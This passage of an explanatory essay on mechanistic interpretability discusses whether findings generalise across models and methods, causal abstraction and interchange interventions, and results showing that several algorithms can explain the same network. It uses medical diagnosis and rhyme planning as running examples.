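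The experiment by Deng and colleagues gives better evidence that results hold across wordings, because they found their feature groups with one template and tested them with another. Replacing one country with another produced the right new answer 96% of the time. However, they selected the country groups partly by checking which removals changed the output most predictably, so this rate applies only to groups chosen that way.

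Topic made a much larger difference. The rate fell to 75% when the replaced concept was the word to be translated, and to 48% when it was a verb the model had to transform, for example into the past tense. Two verbs had especially low rates, "possess" at 6% and "sink" at 20%. Swaps failed both when these verbs were in the prompt and when they were the replacement, which suggests that the method hadn't found stable groups for them. Replacing the relation instead of the concept worked 93% of the time for countries and 98% for translation, but only 23% for verbs. It never worked for synonyms, antonyms or past tenses.

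Countries were also the most successful category in the J-lens swaps, so much of the evidence that models use intermediate concepts comes from a topic on which interventions work unusually well. A country's capital is a well-defined fact, and the two names appear together in many texts, whereas a differential diagnosis depends on several uncertain findings.

### Models and methods

It isn't obvious what it means for two models to have the same mechanism. Trott suggests five ways mechanisms could correspond. They could do the same job, occupy similar layers, emerge at the same stage of training, connect to other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of the space of weights or activity. He thinks only the first is strictly necessary.

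He tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions that differed only in their random seed. For every head, he measured the average share of attention that went to the previous token across ten stories.

Such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, and a single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variance across all the models. In the larger models they emerged slightly earlier and focused more strongly on the previous token. Their location varied much more than their timing. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others, although the architecture and training data were the same.

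Trott chose a simple mechanism because he reasoned that if findings about it don't generalise, findings about other mechanisms are unlikely to. He measured only where the heads attend, not whether they affect the model's predictions. Still, the result suggests that a feature's layer in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a poor guide to where another model would represent the same concept.

By these standards, the Dallas mechanism generalises fairly well, because interventions on the state had similar effects in Gemma and Llama models. Rhyme planning generalises less well, because only a few open models depend on the line break.

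Counting models can exaggerate how much evidence there is. Trott points out that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes. Many also belong to the same family and share much of their design and training data, so the 23 models in the study by Maar and colleagues are not 23 independent tests.

A result should also hold when researchers use a different method to find the concept. Transcoder features, individual neurons and J-lens directions all support a "Texas" step or one like it, and these methods are unlikely to share the same flaws. But the preeclampsia result depends on transcoder features alone. No method works everywhere, and *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports trouble with the J-lens in a much older and smaller model.

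Even when different methods find the same concept in a model, they may not show what the model does with it. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda distinguishes techniques that find a model's variables from those that find its algorithms, and he places the J-lens firmly in the first group. The claim that a model weighs alternatives is about its algorithm. Two models could both represent preeclampsia and gallbladder disease but compare them differently, or not at all.

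### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network carries out a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which consist of variables and rules for computing some of them from others. Changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms has to give the same outcome as making the corresponding change in the algorithm:

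τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

L is the network and H is the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention i on the network into one on the algorithm.

A simple algorithm for the Dallas question has three variables: the city, its state and the state's capital. To test whether the model uses this algorithm, researchers can use activation patching, known in this theory as an interchange intervention. They take the activity that they think represents the state from a run on the Oakland question and insert it into a run on the Dallas question. The algorithm predicts that the model will then answer "Sacramento".

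Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The J-lens success rate of 70% is a similar measure, but a J-lens swap exchanges two directions instead of inserting activity saved from another run.

### When several algorithms pass

A perfect score doesn't single out one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. In its main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another could check whether only the first is true or only the second is. The two algorithms always give the same answers but use different intermediate steps.

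The researchers tested two candidate algorithms against the network, and both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy. There were 159 different ways to locate them among the neurons. The researchers also started from parts of the network and found 85 that computed XOR without the rest. On average, each of these parts had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations found in this second way rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might not have the same problem. They argue that anyone who thinks it disappears in larger models needs to show why.

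Different explanations of the same network don't always conflict. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the level of detail, so one network must have several. For example, a diagram that shows preeclampsia as a single box and a list of all its features can both be right. But the explanations that Méloux and colleagues compared were at the same level of detail and couldn't all be true.

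Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) obtained a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To locate an algorithm's variables, researchers often train a map that describes a layer's activity in new coordinates, then exchange some of those coordinates between runs. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated this map can be. The paper proves that, without such a limit, for any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task, some map will match the two perfectly.

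The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that for each output, every layer has some activity that leads to it. It also assumes that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order and that it solves the task. Roughly, a layer that keeps all inputs distinct still contains enough information to work out the algorithm's answer. A flexible enough map can compute that answer itself and then produce activity that makes the network output it.

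The same thing can happen in practice, even when the network doesn't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used a complicated map to achieve almost perfect accuracy on sentences like the one about John and Mary in untrained Pythia models with random weights. The largest model they tested could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complicated map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training. The accuracy of a simple linear map followed the model's own performance much more closely.

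### Replies to the non-uniqueness results

One reply is the pragmatic view, discussed by Méloux and colleagues, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, as long as it lets us predict and control the model. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since it would mean rejecting a completely different account only because it uses one more neuron.

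Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem by Sutter and colleagues and compare it to an old philosophical argument that, if computation is defined loosely enough, almost any physical object performs any computation. They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in such cases, because the map lets researchers control the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases.

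Their example is a child who sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child succeeds with shapes and faces because of a general procedure for comparing pairs, the same procedure should work with arrows. The complicated maps fail this kind of test, since their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that weren't used in training.

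Allowing only linear maps, a common safeguard, isn't sufficient. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can connect unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. For example, a map could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where each variable is in the network.

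Flexible maps, like the illusions that trained directions can produce, are less of a concern for the main experiments on Claude models. But those experiments still face the simpler problem that several algorithms can predict the same answers. This may not matter if we only want to control the answer, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the model weighs alternatives, because the competing explanations disagree about whether it does.

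Suppose two made-up models diagnose a patient using p, the support for preeclampsia in the patient's symptoms, and g, the support for gallbladder disease. Both models give preeclampsia a strength of p and answer with the stronger diagnosis. The independent model gives gallbladder disease a strength of ⅔g. The competing model gives it a strength of g − ½p, so evidence for preeclampsia suppresses it. Both models choose preeclampsia whenever p is greater than ⅔g, so they always give the same answer, even when p or g is replaced with a value from another patient. The answers alone therefore can't show which model weighs the diagnoses against each other.

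Inserting the strength of gallbladder disease directly would distinguish the two models. Both choose preeclampsia for a patient with p = 4 and g = 3. Suppose this patient's gallbladder strength is replaced with that of a patient with p = 12 and g = 9. In the independent model, the inserted strength is 6, so it exceeds 4 and the answer changes to gallbladder disease. In the competing model, it is only 3 because the second patient's strong evidence for preeclampsia has already lowered it, so the answer stays the same. A real test would require researchers to know which activity represents that strength, but the example shows that an additional kind of intervention can rule out an explanation that passed all the earlier ones.

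### What a single case can establish

One good case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. The carrot couplet is a counterexample to the claim that language models never prepare a rhyme before they start the line, even if no other poem works the same way. A single case can also count against a claim that something always holds. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, is a counterexample to the claim that every large model relies on the line break for its rhyme.

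Selecting cases does less harm to this kind of argument. Searching hundreds of poems for an example of planning doesn't make the planning in that example less real, but it raises the chance that some poem will look planned by accident. The case therefore needs good controls. This is a reason to trust the carrot couplet, where also suppressing the runner-up removed the new answer, more than the preeclampsia case, which had no such control.

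Single cases also supply hypotheses specific enough to be proven wrong. The Dallas graph identified six groups of features and predicted what inhibiting them would do, and other researchers could check those predictions in Llama's neurons. The rhyme experiment pointed to the line break, a position that later researchers would otherwise have had little reason to test.

Sometimes people want to understand a single case. A hospital investigating why a model missed a diagnosis needs an explanation of that decision, not a general law about language models. Trott considers the objection that automated tools could soon analyse every model separately, making generalisation unnecessary. He replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe how the models resemble each other and differ.

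The hospital would also have to test other phrasings of the patient's record, because an explanation that holds for only one is of little use. It could randomly sample 20 versions that doctors might plausibly write and suppress the leading diagnosis at the same dose in each. If the runner-up named in advance replaced it all 20 times, the hospital could be 95% confident that the same would happen for at least 86% of such versions.
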